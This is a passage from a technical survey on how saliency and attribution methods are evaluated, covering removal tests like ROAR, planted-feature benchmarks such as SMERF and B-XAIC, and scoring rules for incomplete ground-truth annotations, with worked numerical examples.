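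This distinction weakens a claim about breast ultrasound in *Beyond Classification* (2026). A network's internal features separated the classes better for images showing only the background (silhouette score 0.631) than for images showing only the lesion (0.250), where a score of 1 would mean tight, well-separated groups. *Beyond Classification* takes this as a sign that ordinary training leads classifiers to rely on the background. Classifiers may well do so, but the scores measure how features cluster, not what the classifier predicts. The classifier's accuracy on each kind of image would be better evidence.

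ROAR (remove and retrain), a popular test of explanation methods, also fails to separate the evidence a model used from the evidence available to it. It deletes the pixels that the explanation ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains the model again. The larger the drop in accuracy, the better the explanation scores. Given a faithful map of the rabbit network, ROAR would delete the animals and burrows, but the retrained network could still get about 80% right from the strips. The map would score poorly because it left out the strips, which the original network had ignored.

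*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious problem, caused by negative attributions. Suppose long ears count towards "hare" and against "rabbit". ROAR deletes the ears from photographs of hares, where their attribution is high, but keeps them in photographs of rabbits with longish ears, where it is negative. The new network can then learn that visible ears mean "rabbit", a clue that the deletion created and that wasn't in the original data.

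Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of deleting them, and retraining only the network's final layer. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the network can't learn to detect features it previously ignored. They compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and integrated gradients on three small image datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, all three methods scored worse than a random ranking on ROAR. Integrated gradients consistently ranked first in the tests that kept the highest-ranked pixels.

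They consider this a success because theory favours integrated gradients, but this assumes part of what the test was meant to establish. Such assumptions are risky, since integrated gradients did about as well as a random ranking on a larger network they tested, the transformer SwinT.

### Entering the published truth as an explanation

Retraining is better suited to checking the annotation itself. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, did this for graphs by treating the published answer as if an explanation method had produced it. They entered three artificial explanations:

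- Truth, which ranks the edges in the published answer highest
- Inverse, which ranks all the other edges highest
- Random, which ranks the edges by chance

For each one, they removed the top 10% of edges from every graph, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step they fine-tuned the network on the reduced graphs and measured its accuracy on reduced test graphs. The GInX score is 1 minus this accuracy, so a high score means the removed edges were informative.

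In the artificial dataset BA-HouseGrid, the network has to tell whether a graph contains a house or a grid, and the published answer covers about 6.5% of the edges. Removing 10% of the edges in Truth's order therefore removes the whole motif, and accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy didn't fall when the same share was removed in Inverse's order. The marked edges were enough for the fine-tuned network, which did much worse without them. Amara and colleagues found the same contrast on the other four datasets with a published answer, and they recommend the procedure for validating such answers.

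However, on every dataset except Benzene, a set of molecules, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the edges marked in the published answer. One reason the paper gives is that a random choice includes some marked edges, and losing a few can spoil a motif. If each edge has a 20% chance of removal, a house motif with six edges loses at least one with probability $1 - 0.8^6 = 0.74$, and a grid with twelve edges does with probability 0.93. So the test can distinguish a good answer from its opposite, but on most of these datasets it can't show that the marked edges matter more than a random selection.

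On MNISTbin, which represents handwritten digits as graphs, removing most of the edges changed accuracy by only about 0.01. Amara and colleagues suggest that the network uses the features attached to nodes and edges more than the connections. If so, no set of edges, including the published one, explains much about the prediction.

Fine-tuning also limits what the test can show about the original network. Without it, accuracy on BA-HouseGrid fell even in Inverse's order, while the motif was still intact. Amara and colleagues attribute this drop to graphs unlike those the network was trained on. But the network may also have used the other edges, for example through the node-degree rule, and then learned to recognise the motif during fine-tuning. The result fits both explanations, so it validates the published answer as a description of the data but doesn't establish whether the original network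 used it.

### Unnatural inputs

Testing the original model without retraining avoids this problem, but the damaged inputs may make its predictions unreliable. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this effect in a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. They ran the deletion test on patches of each scan and averaged the model's confidence over the deletions, so a lower score means a better explanation.

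| How they removed patches | Random order | Six saliency methods |
|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 0.355 | 0.346–0.358 |
| Left out of the transformer's attention | 0.512 | 0.336–0.417 |

When patches were covered in black, every method looked about as bad as a random order. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so the model's confidence probably collapsed whichever patches were covered. When patches were instead left out of the attention calculation, the rest of the scan stayed unchanged, and all six methods did clearly better than random.

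Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with attention, were the best two methods under all four kinds of patch removal that Poolpol and colleagues tried, with only small differences between them. These results give less support than the paper suggests to its claim that the ranking of methods depends on how patches are removed. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so a stronger one might behave differently. The comparison with a random order is more useful, because if random removal does as much damage as removal guided by a map, the evaluator should try another way of replacing patches before blaming the map.

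A replacement can also reveal what it was meant to hide, because a rabbit-shaped hole still shows the rabbit's outline. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests networks on pictures of clothing with planted shortcuts, showing each network the object alone and the shortcut alone. When the shortcut is a background, the paper fills the object's place with a neutral background so that the cut-out doesn't reveal the object's shape.

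### When removal tests and annotations disagree

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, tested whether removal tests and planted answers agree in simple artificial data. They generated eight datasets in which each series had 150 time steps of noise with one pattern added, such as a wave or a pulse. In four datasets the pattern was stronger in class 1 than in class 0, and in the other four it was longer. They trained two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, and scored three saliency methods in two ways. The ground-truth score measured how well a saliency map matched the planted pattern. The removal score compared the model's confidence after removing the lowest-ranked steps with its confidence after removing the highest-ranked ones.

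The ground-truth scores were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal scores were better for class 0 in six. For individual series, the average correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. An evaluator using only one type of score could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which class has better explanations.

The reversal comes mainly from ResNet. When the published scores are averaged separately for each network, removal favoured class 0 on nearly every dataset for ResNet but class 1 on most datasets for InceptionTime. For InceptionTime, the two kinds of score usually favoured the same class. The disagreement may therefore reflect how ResNet responds to damaged series.

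The annotation may also be at fault. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a model may legitimately use only the points where a pattern starts or ends, although their annotation covers the whole pattern. This would explain why both scores were low when the pattern was a simple shift in level, since a faithful map would highlight the two edges of the shift and miss most of the marked steps. The evaluator can't tell from the comparison alone whether the removal test, the annotation or the maps caused the disagreement, and would need to change the edges and the middle of the pattern separately.

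### Two faithfulness tests, opposite rankings

Even with natural inputs, two tests of faithfulness can disagree because they test different claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves this with a four-feature model whose score is 20 when all four features are present. One explanation lists features 2 and 3, and another lists features 3 and 4.

| Features named | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
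|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 5 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 1 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

Features 2 and 3 preserve slightly more of the score by themselves, so that pair does better on sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score more, so that pair does better on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, and measuring more carefully wouldn't remove the conflict.

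Removing one feature at a time gives a third ranking. The score falls by 12 without feature 1, by 3 without feature 2, by 2 without feature 3 and by 1 without feature 4. An explanation that names the top two, features 1 and 2, does worst on both tests in the table. Those two features alone give a score of only 1, because feature 1 has most of its effect in combination with features 3 and 4.

The evaluator therefore has to decide what the explanation is supposed to show. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement* describes a hypothetical model in which a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score when they occur together, but nothing separately. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each feature 2, so a letter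 with two reasons would name the late payments and the enquiries.

That is a defensible way to divide responsibility for the score. But correcting the record of credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the letter. If that record contained a mistake, the letter wouldn't prompt the applicant to look for it. Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but it could leave out other faults that matter. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both, correcting only one wouldn't change the score, so neither would appear in the letter.

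## How can a benchmark know what its model relies on?

Users of an existing benchmark have to find out afterwards what the model relies on, but people building a new one can settle much of this in advance by controlling the data, testing the trained model or writing the model themselves.

| Design | Why the makers trust the answer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Make only the marked feature predictive | The model couldn't be accurate without it | Which part of the feature the model uses |
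| Change the trained model's inputs | The output changes with the feature | How to divide credit when features interact |
| Write the model by hand | The formula gives the answer | Whether the results apply to trained networks |

### Labels that only a watermark predicts

A benchmark maker who wants a network to rely on a watermark can't just add one to every photograph of one bird species, because the network could ignore it and recognise the bird. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) solves this by weakening the link between the birds and the labels before adding the watermark. Each label is kept with probability $r$ and otherwise swapped for the other species. A classifier that sees only the original photographs then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$.

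They then add the watermark so that it matches the new labels. With $r = 0.5$, the bird carries no information about the label, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark. Luck is unlikely, since guessing on 200 test photographs reaches at least 60% accuracy only about 0.3% of the time.

An earlier benchmark of dog and bird pictures shows why this step matters. Each animal had its own kind of background, and the makers declared the background the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these pictures could do well with the background alone or the animal alone, so the background was only one of two possible correct explanations.

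Their masks also account for networks that use the absence of a watermark as evidence. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, a network may rely only on the top edge and assign an image to the second class when that edge is empty. The mask therefore covers every place where either class could have a watermark.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images of pairs of similar species, which they altered with a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. A saliency map of such a network should place nearly all its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there, but the altered regions covered an average of 40% of the image.

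Some attribution outside the region may be correct. To detect that a region is unusually bright, a network may compare it with the rest of the photograph, which then acts like a suppressor variable. The design ensures that the network has to use the altered region, but it doesn't prevent the network from using the rest of the photograph as well.

### Planted words

The same method works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Networks trained on these reviews were more than 97% accurate, so they had to be using the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention weight, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

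The network's design may explain part of this. A recurrent layer mixes information from the surrounding words before the network computes attention, so the weight on "fruity" may reflect a nearby article. A user who reads the weights as a list of important words would still be misled.

Models that select some words and classify from those alone did much better, and most selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of the review matched the label, and those in the other half were set at random to all "a" or all "the". These models still chose almost only articles, but some came from the uninformative half.

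### Shapes on crowded backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues control the background instead of the labels. Their images show a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a page from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and all six classes use the same set of backgrounds. The test images use different pages from the training images. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so Domeniconi and colleagues reasonably infer that the networks rely on the shapes.

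This doesn't establish which pixels of a shape they use. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner, while the mask marks the whole figure. Domeniconi and colleagues score maps by their cosine similarity to the mask. If a network relied equally on a quarter of the marked pixels and on nothing else, a perfectly faithful map would score

$$\frac{|A|}{\sqrt{|A|}\sqrt{|M|}} = \sqrt{\frac{|A|}{|M|}} = \sqrt{0.25} = 0.5,$$

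where $A$ is the set of pixels the network uses and $M$ is the mask. A network may also need the area inside an empty circle to tell that it is empty, even if the mask covers only the line.

### Two boxes and a letter

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that identifies baseball bats. The network might rely on the bat, as people expect, or on a hitter and a glove, or it might use the glove only when a hitter is present. The paper's benchmark, SMERF, imitates such rules with simple objects and checks which rule each network has learned.

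Each image is 64 × 64 pixels, with white objects in random places on a black background. It can contain the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and may also contain a large box (10 × 10 pixels), a small box (4 × 4 pixels) or both. That gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ combinations, which Kim and colleagues call buckets. They label the buckets according to seven rules and leave out any bucket that a rule doesn't label.

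| Setting | Rule for the label |
|---|---|
| Simple-FR | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Simple-NR | 0 for A, 1 for B |
| Complex-FR | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 |
| Complex-CR1 | With the small box, check for the large box; without it, read the letter |
| Complex-CR2 | With the large box, check for the small box; without it, read the letter |
| Complex-CR3 | With the small box, read the letter; without it, check for the large box |
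| Complex-CR4 | With the large box, read the letter; without it, check for the small box |

Kim and colleagues trained a network on each rule and tested it on new images from every bucket. Some buckets differ by a single object, so the test shows whether adding or removing that object changes the prediction as the rule requires. Accuracy was at least 90% in every bucket and 100% in most. For each bucket, they then listed the objects a saliency map should highlight and those it should avoid.

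They tested ten saliency methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. To compute IoU, they kept each map's highest-scoring pixels, as many as the relevant objects contain. An IoU of 0.5 then means two thirds of those pixels lie on the relevant objects. Most methods averaged an IoU above 0.5 in the simple settings, but none did in the complex ones. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network, narrowly reached a mass accuracy of 0.5 in the complex settings.

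Maps also got worse when an image contained more objects, even if the rule stayed the same. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user couldn't have worked out which rule the network had learned. Maps were also worse for complex rules than for simple ones in two larger networks and in networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image.

### One set of labels, two rules

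The verification in SMERF fixes which label the network gives each combination, but not how it gets there. These are the labels for Complex-CR2 when the image contains a letter:

| Letter | No box | Large box only | Small box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Kim and colleagues' rule checks for the large box first, but a network could check the letter first. If the letter is A, it outputs 1 only when both boxes are present. If the letter is B, it outputs 1 unless the large box appears without the small one. Both rules give the same labels in all eight cases, so accuracy can't show which one the network uses.

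This affects what counts as a correct map. Under SMERF, a correct map for an image with a B and both boxes highlights the boxes and avoids the letter. But if the baseline is an image with an A and no boxes, the exact Shapley values are 0.5 for the letter, 0.5 for the small box and 0 for the large box. An explanation with these values would have a mass accuracy of 0.5 and would narrowly fail, because SMERF requires more than 0.5.

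This choice of answer may therefore explain some of the poor results on branching rules, but it can't explain the failures on Complex-FR, where the letter never affects the label. Only one method, a version of LRP, succeeded there in every bucket that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects.

A network's score can also change without changing the predicted label. If adding a letter lowers the score for class 1 from 0.99 to 0.80, accuracy stays the same, but a map that highlights the letter reflects a real effect. Verification should therefore record scores as well as labels.

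### Measuring the trained model

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure what a model relies on directly, from how its score changes when parts of the image are removed. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce a kind of image that was absent from training. The method works even if the model is often wrong, because it measures the trained model's own behavior.

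They extend this to three other kinds of data. They turn the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then turn each silhouette into a time series by tracing its outline and recording the distance to its centre. They also train a network on tables with three numerical features. They score each map by how much its distribution of importance overlaps with that of the measured answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

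| Data | Model's F1 | Highest-scoring method | Lowest-scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.89 | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, 0.38 | LIME, 0.29 |
| Time series | 0.63 | RISE, 0.52 | KernelSHAP, 0.01 |
| Tables | 0.98 | Gradient, 0.98 | LIME, 0.56 |

These rankings should be read with caution. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest score in the table but the highest AUC (0.93), while the gradient and integrated gradients had AUCs near 0.5. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients tied, but their results aren't independent. Sarpong and Commey note that a common version of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients when the changes in the input are small.

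The gradient's success on tables follows almost directly from how the answer is defined. Each feature has levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and its importance is the change in the model's output when the feature drops by one step. A gradient measures nearly the same thing. The label depends on whether

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

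For the input (1, 0.5, 0.5), the sum is 0.77. The sine curve is flat at $x_1 = 1$, so lowering $x_1$ by one step hardly changes the sum. If the network's output follows the sum, $x_1$ gets about 1% of the importance. But setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the sum to 0.27 and reverses the label, which gives $x_1$ 65% of the importance. Both figures come from interventions on the same model. A method that compares the input with zero, as integrated gradients did here, loses points because it measures the effect of the second intervention.

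### A model that consists of its answer

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, avoid uncertainty about the model by writing one themselves. For a photograph with an object mask $G$, their model's output when only the pixels in $S$ are visible is

$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

If the mask has 1,000 pixels and 400 of them are visible, the output is 0.4 regardless of the background. Each visible pixel in the mask adds 1/1,000 to the output, and pixels outside the mask add nothing. Because the pixels don't interact, there is only one way to divide the credit among them.

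This model isn't a neural network, so it can't be used to test Grad-CAM and related methods, which need a network's internal layers. It can only test methods that use just inputs and outputs. Researchers test sparse autoencoders on artificial vectors with planted features, which similarly provide a known answer but don't show that a language model works the same way.

In the experiment that Rashid and colleagues call fully unbiased, the ground truth is exact, but the choice of model can still favour some explanation methods. Their own method divides a photograph into regions of similar colour and coherent shape, which often follow the edges of objects, so a model that relies on the whole object favours it. A model that relied on half an object, or on a patch crossing the object's boundary, would provide an equally exact ground truth and a harder test.

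They also score maps of real networks against object masks, and argue that a mismatch between the mask and the network shouldn't bias the comparison because all the methods face the same conditions. But the same mismatch can help one method and hurt another, as with the badminton racket.

### Molecules with known rules

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, use real molecules but generate the labels with explicit rules. They selected 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and defined seven tasks:

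- Three ask whether the molecule contains boron, phosphorus or any halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine).
- Two look for larger structures: indole, which consists of two fused rings, and any of 480 patterns known to cause false positives in laboratory tests (PAINS).
- Two concern rings: whether the molecule has more than four, and whether any ring has more than six atoms.

The rules identify the atoms and, where relevant, the bonds that determine a positive label. This makes the answer certain for the data, which isn't possible when the label is a laboratory measurement such as toxicity. Proszewska and colleagues also test molecules without the pattern. They expect all atoms in such a molecule to have similar attributions, so a map with any outlier fails.

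Several methods did well on only one of these tests. On the graph network GIN, Guided Backpropagation had an average AUROC of 0.87 when the pattern was present but passed the outlier test only 41% of the time when it was absent. PGMExplainer, which fits a probabilistic model to the network's predictions, had an AUROC of 0.76 and passed the outlier test 98% of the time. However, an explanation that fails the outlier test may still be correct, because the map should be uneven if the network's score depends more on one atom than on the others.

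Proszewska and colleagues first suggest that GIN's high accuracy means it uses appropriate chemical principles. Accuracy alone can't show this, as we saw with the second rule in the house and ring graphs. They provide better evidence by replacing marked atoms with carbon and testing GIN again against the original labels.

| Task | F1 before replacement | F1 after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Boron | 99.8% | 0.0% |
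| Phosphorus | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| Halogens | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Indole | 99.3% | 8.6% |
| PAINS | 94.0% | 39.6% |

For boron, phosphorus and halogens, the network clearly needs the marked atoms. It also recognised them almost perfectly in artificial molecules made of random atoms, so it probably doesn't need their usual chemical surroundings.

In indole, eight of the nine ring atoms are already carbon, so the replacement can change only the nitrogen. The test shows that the nitrogen matters but gives no evidence about the other eight marked atoms. For PAINS, the network may use evidence outside the marked patterns, or enough of a pattern may remain after the replacement for the network to recognize it. Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully guarantee that the networks rely only on the intended structures.

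### Counting rings without finding one

The replacement test left out the ring tasks, since changing an element leaves the rings in place. For one of these tasks, there is a simple alternative rule. In a connected molecule with $N$ atoms and $E$ bonds, the number of rings, counted in the usual way, is

$$E - N + 1.$$

Naphthalene, for example, has two fused rings made of ten carbon atoms joined by eleven bonds, and $11 - 10 + 1 = 2$. A network can therefore detect more than four rings by checking whether a molecule has at least four more bonds than atoms.

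If $d_i$ is the number of atoms bonded to atom $i$, then $E - N$ is the sum of $d_i/2 - 1$ over all atoms. An atom with two neighbours contributes 0, one with three contributes 0.5, and one at the end of a chain contributes −0.5. A faithful map of this rule would highlight branching points, whether or not they are in a ring, and assign zero to many of the ring atoms that the benchmark marks.

GIN's results are compatible with this rule. Its macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight, was 99.5% for counting rings but 70.0% for detecting large ones, a task the formula can't solve. The difference is weak evidence, because fewer than 6% of the molecules have a large ring. But the explanation methods also scored lowest on the ring tasks, and even faithful maps would score low there if the network counted bonds and atoms.

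Unlike the degree rule in some artificial graphs, this formula holds for every connected molecule, so collecting more ordinary molecules couldn't show whether the network uses it. One test would be to add a loose atom, such as a sodium ion, to the graph of a molecule with exactly five rings. The molecule still has five rings, but the formula gives four. The benchmark's data excludes such ions, so the test would be fair only if the network also saw loose atoms in training.

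### Simple tasks and natural data

Proszewska and colleagues describe their benchmark as a unit test, a basic check that a method should pass before anyone tries it on harder problems. This is a good argument if the method was designed for the kind of input in the test. But Grad-CAM's coarse grid might make it miss a 4 × 4 box even if it works well on a large animal.

A method's success is also hard to generalise. When Kim and colleagues replaced SMERF's black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums, the lowest scores fell further, even for simple rules. They regard the scores on black backgrounds as a rough, optimistic upper bound for realistic data. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, SHAP found large watermarks more reliably than small ones, but people most need help finding artefacts they would otherwise overlook.

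Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial run on the kind of data a developer plans to study, with a known feature planted in it. This makes the test more relevant, but with $r = 0.5$ the network learns little besides the planted feature. A higher $r$ lets it use the original evidence as well, at the cost of a less exact answer. Suppose a network is always right and would be just as accurate with the planted feature alone. If credit for accuracy is divided by Shapley values, the planted feature deserves a share of at least

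$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\left[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\right]}{1-0.5} = 1.5-r.$$

With $r = 0.8$, any share from 70% to 100% is acceptable. This range widens as the task becomes more like an ordinary one.

### Before publishing the answer

As in the rabbit and hare example, a designer can test what the model relies on by predicting the label from simple statistics, changing the marked and unmarked parts of the inputs, and retraining without the marked part. For the molecules, a simple classifier trained on the numbers of atoms and bonds would have revealed the ring formula.

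Changes to the inputs have to alter everything the annotation marks, such as a whole indole rather than only its nitrogen. If unmarked parts also affect the score, the designer should add them to the annotation or change the training data.

It also helps to test a benchmark on explanations whose quality is already known. The measured effects should get the highest score, and maps that ignore the model should do badly. Domeniconi and colleagues tried this with a map that gave every pixel a value of 0.5, except for one 0 and one 1. It did about as well as real saliency maps on Average Drop, a common test that dims the image according to the map and measures the model's loss of confidence. An exact Shapley explanation would similarly have shown that SMERF's answer for branching rules depends on the method of assigning credit.

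The designer should repeat the checks on several networks and publish those networks with the data. The designer should also state what replaces a removed feature and how the answer treats a missing pattern. Anyone who trains a new network on the same data has to rerun the interventions.

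## How should evidence outside the annotation be scored?

Adding unmarked evidence to the annotation doesn't always solve the problem, because some annotations can never be complete. Nobody can list everything in a photograph that might help identify a rabbit, and even text rationales meant to be exhaustive may miss some evidence. In such cases, the scoring rule has to allow for evidence that nobody marked.

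### Taking the best of several answers

One approach is to accept more than one answer. GraphXAI, the software library introduced in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, compares an explanation with every answer on a list $\zeta$ and keeps the best result:

$$\text{GEA} = \max_{M \in \zeta} \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

The fraction is IoU written with counts, where $TP$ is the number of parts both highlighted and marked in answer $M$, $FP$ is the number only highlighted, and $FN$ is the number only marked. MUTAG is a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. For the label "mutagenic", the library's makers consider a carbon ring with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group a valid explanation.

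*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, by Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, uses a similar rule for molecules that contain the same structure twice. It scores the map against the first copy, the second copy and both together, then keeps the highest AUROC. Including both together matters because a network may use both copies. If a molecule of 20 atoms has two separate benzene rings, a map that highlights them equally has an AUROC of 0.79 when only one ring is marked and 1.00 when both are.

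Every added answer also makes it easier to score well by luck. Suppose a molecule has ten atoms, the accepted answers are pairs that share no atoms, and a random map highlights two atoms. The map could highlight any of 45 pairs.

| Accepted answers | Pairs that score 1 | Pairs that score 1/3 | Pairs that score 0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 28 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2 | 28 | 15 | 0.25 |
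| 3 | 3 | 36 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 0 | 0.41 |

A map with one right atom and one wrong atom scores 1/3. That is well above chance with one accepted answer, exactly at chance with three, and below chance with five. Accepting more than one answer also raises the chance baseline for AUROC above the usual 0.5. If a ten-atom molecule has two fluorine atoms and either is an acceptable answer, a random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.70.

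Both papers include random explanations as a control. These need to be scored with the same best-match rule on the same inputs, because the number of accepted answers varies from graph to graph. The highest possible score also needs checking. GraphXAI's experiments keep the top 25% of each map, so in a neighbourhood of 40 nodes whose only motif is a five-node house, a map that ranks the house nodes highest scores only 0.50.

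### The right answer for another model

An explanation's best match among the accepted answers shows that it fits a rule some model could use, which may not be the rule this model uses. Suppose a molecule contains both an NH₂ and an NO₂ group, and that replacing the NO₂ lowers a network's score for "mutagenic" from 0.95 to 0.10, while replacing the NH₂ only lowers it to 0.94. A map that highlights the ring with the NH₂ is wrong about this network, but it scores 1 because it matches an accepted answer.

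Benchmarks can fix this by keeping only the answers that interventions have confirmed for the network being explained. Here that removes the NH₂ answer. If replacing each group alone did not change the score but replacing both lowered it, the network could use either group, and both answers should stay on the list.

GraphXAI also includes a generator, ShapeGGen, which is meant to give every prediction a unique correct explanation. It plants motifs such as houses in a large graph and labels each node by the number of motifs in its immediate neighbourhood. But in the standard dataset, four of each node's eleven features also correlate with the label, so a network may rely partly on those features instead of the houses. The library provides separate correct explanations for nodes, edges and features, but these don't show how much a trained network relies on each.

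A longer list of accepted answers doesn't help if it omits the evidence the network uses. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues noticed that explanations matched the accepted answers less well later in training, even when the networks weren't overfitting. The networks may have started using other evidence, or the explanation methods may have become less faithful. Either change would lower the best-match score.

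### Masks of increasing size

Arras and colleagues also supply several answers for their complex questions, but they report a separate score for each. Their masks are nested, so each contains the one before it:

- *Unique*: objects that the question identifies individually, such as "the grey cube"
- *First-non-empty*: these objects plus the last non-empty group that the question's program found
- *Union*: every object the program selected at any step
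- *All objects*: everything in the scene except the background

The narrowest mask can leave out objects needed to answer the question. For "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", it contains the cube but none of the objects to be counted, which the second mask adds.

The table shows mass accuracy on correctly answered questions, excluding counting questions, which the network answered less accurately. The first row is the score of a map that gives every pixel the same value. This score is approximate because it comes from the average size of each mask over all questions.

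| Map | Unique | First-non-empty | Union | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| LRP | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation are nearly tied on the narrowest mask. The wider masks show that integrated gradients puts most of its remaining attribution on other objects that the question's program selected, while a quarter of Guided Backpropagation's attribution lies outside every object. Scoring with a single mask would have counted both as the same kind of error.

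The choice of mask can also change which method ranks first. LRP leads integrated gradients by 0.15 on the narrowest mask but trails by 0.01 on the widest. Evaluators should therefore choose the main mask before seeing the results, or report results for every mask. Grad-CAM's score more than doubles from the narrowest mask to the widest, but the uniform map's score triples, so Grad-CAM gets worse relative to chance.

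Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on simple questions, with only the target object marked. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.71 on those questions with an average colour as its starting image but only 0.27 with a black one. If the network used evidence beyond the target, this tuning could have selected settings that hid that evidence.

Even the widest mask leaves out some possible evidence. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the network could use an object's shadow to recognise its shape, but shadows are background in all four masks.

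### A third label

A yes-or-no mask gives the same label to a part that someone tested and found irrelevant and a part that nobody considered. A dataset can separate these cases with three labels: known relevant, known irrelevant and unjudged. Only the first two affect the score.

*Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a well-known dataset that lost such a distinction. Its makers took descriptions of mushrooms from a field guide and labelled each one edible or poisonous. They labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility poisonous, which is a sensible precaution for anyone picking mushrooms. But the dataset doesn't record which ones were unknown, so a classifier that correctly calls one of them edible is marked wrong.

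Search engine researchers have faced this problem for decades. They test systems on large document collections, but people judge only some of the documents for relevance to each topic. *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) describes a typical collection of about 800,000 documents, of which people had judged only 1,000 to 2,000 per topic. The judged documents came from a *pool* of those that participating systems had ranked highest. The usual scores treated every unjudged document as irrelevant.

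Buckley and Voorhees designed a score called *bpref* that uses only judged documents. If a topic has $R$ documents known to be relevant, then

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r} \left( 1 - \frac{\text{number of } n \text{ ranked above } r}{R} \right),$$

where $r$ is a relevant document and $n$ is one of the first $R$ known irrelevant documents in the system's ranking. Unjudged documents can't change the result, wherever they appear.

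To test the idea, they randomly deleted judgments from three collections and checked whether the ranking of systems changed. They used a variant of bpref suited to topics with few relevant documents, and treated two rankings as equivalent if their correlation (Kendall's τ) was above 0.9. On the noisiest collection, bpref's ranking stayed equivalent to the original until half the judgments were gone, and on another until only a quarter remained. The ranking by mean average precision, a standard score, changed sooner.

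### One map under two rules

The wildlife camera's photograph of a rabbit, divided into 20 patches, shows how the third label affects the evaluation of a saliency map. The rabbit covers four patches, which are known to be relevant because replacing the animal lowered the network's score. The data strip covers five, which count as irrelevant because replacing it barely changed the score. Suppose nobody has tested the other 11, which include the burrow.

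| Part | Label | Patches | Highlighted by the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | Relevant | 4 | 3 |
| Data strip | Irrelevant | 5 | 1 |
| Burrow | Unjudged | 4 | 4 |
| Grass and sky | Unjudged | 7 | 0 |

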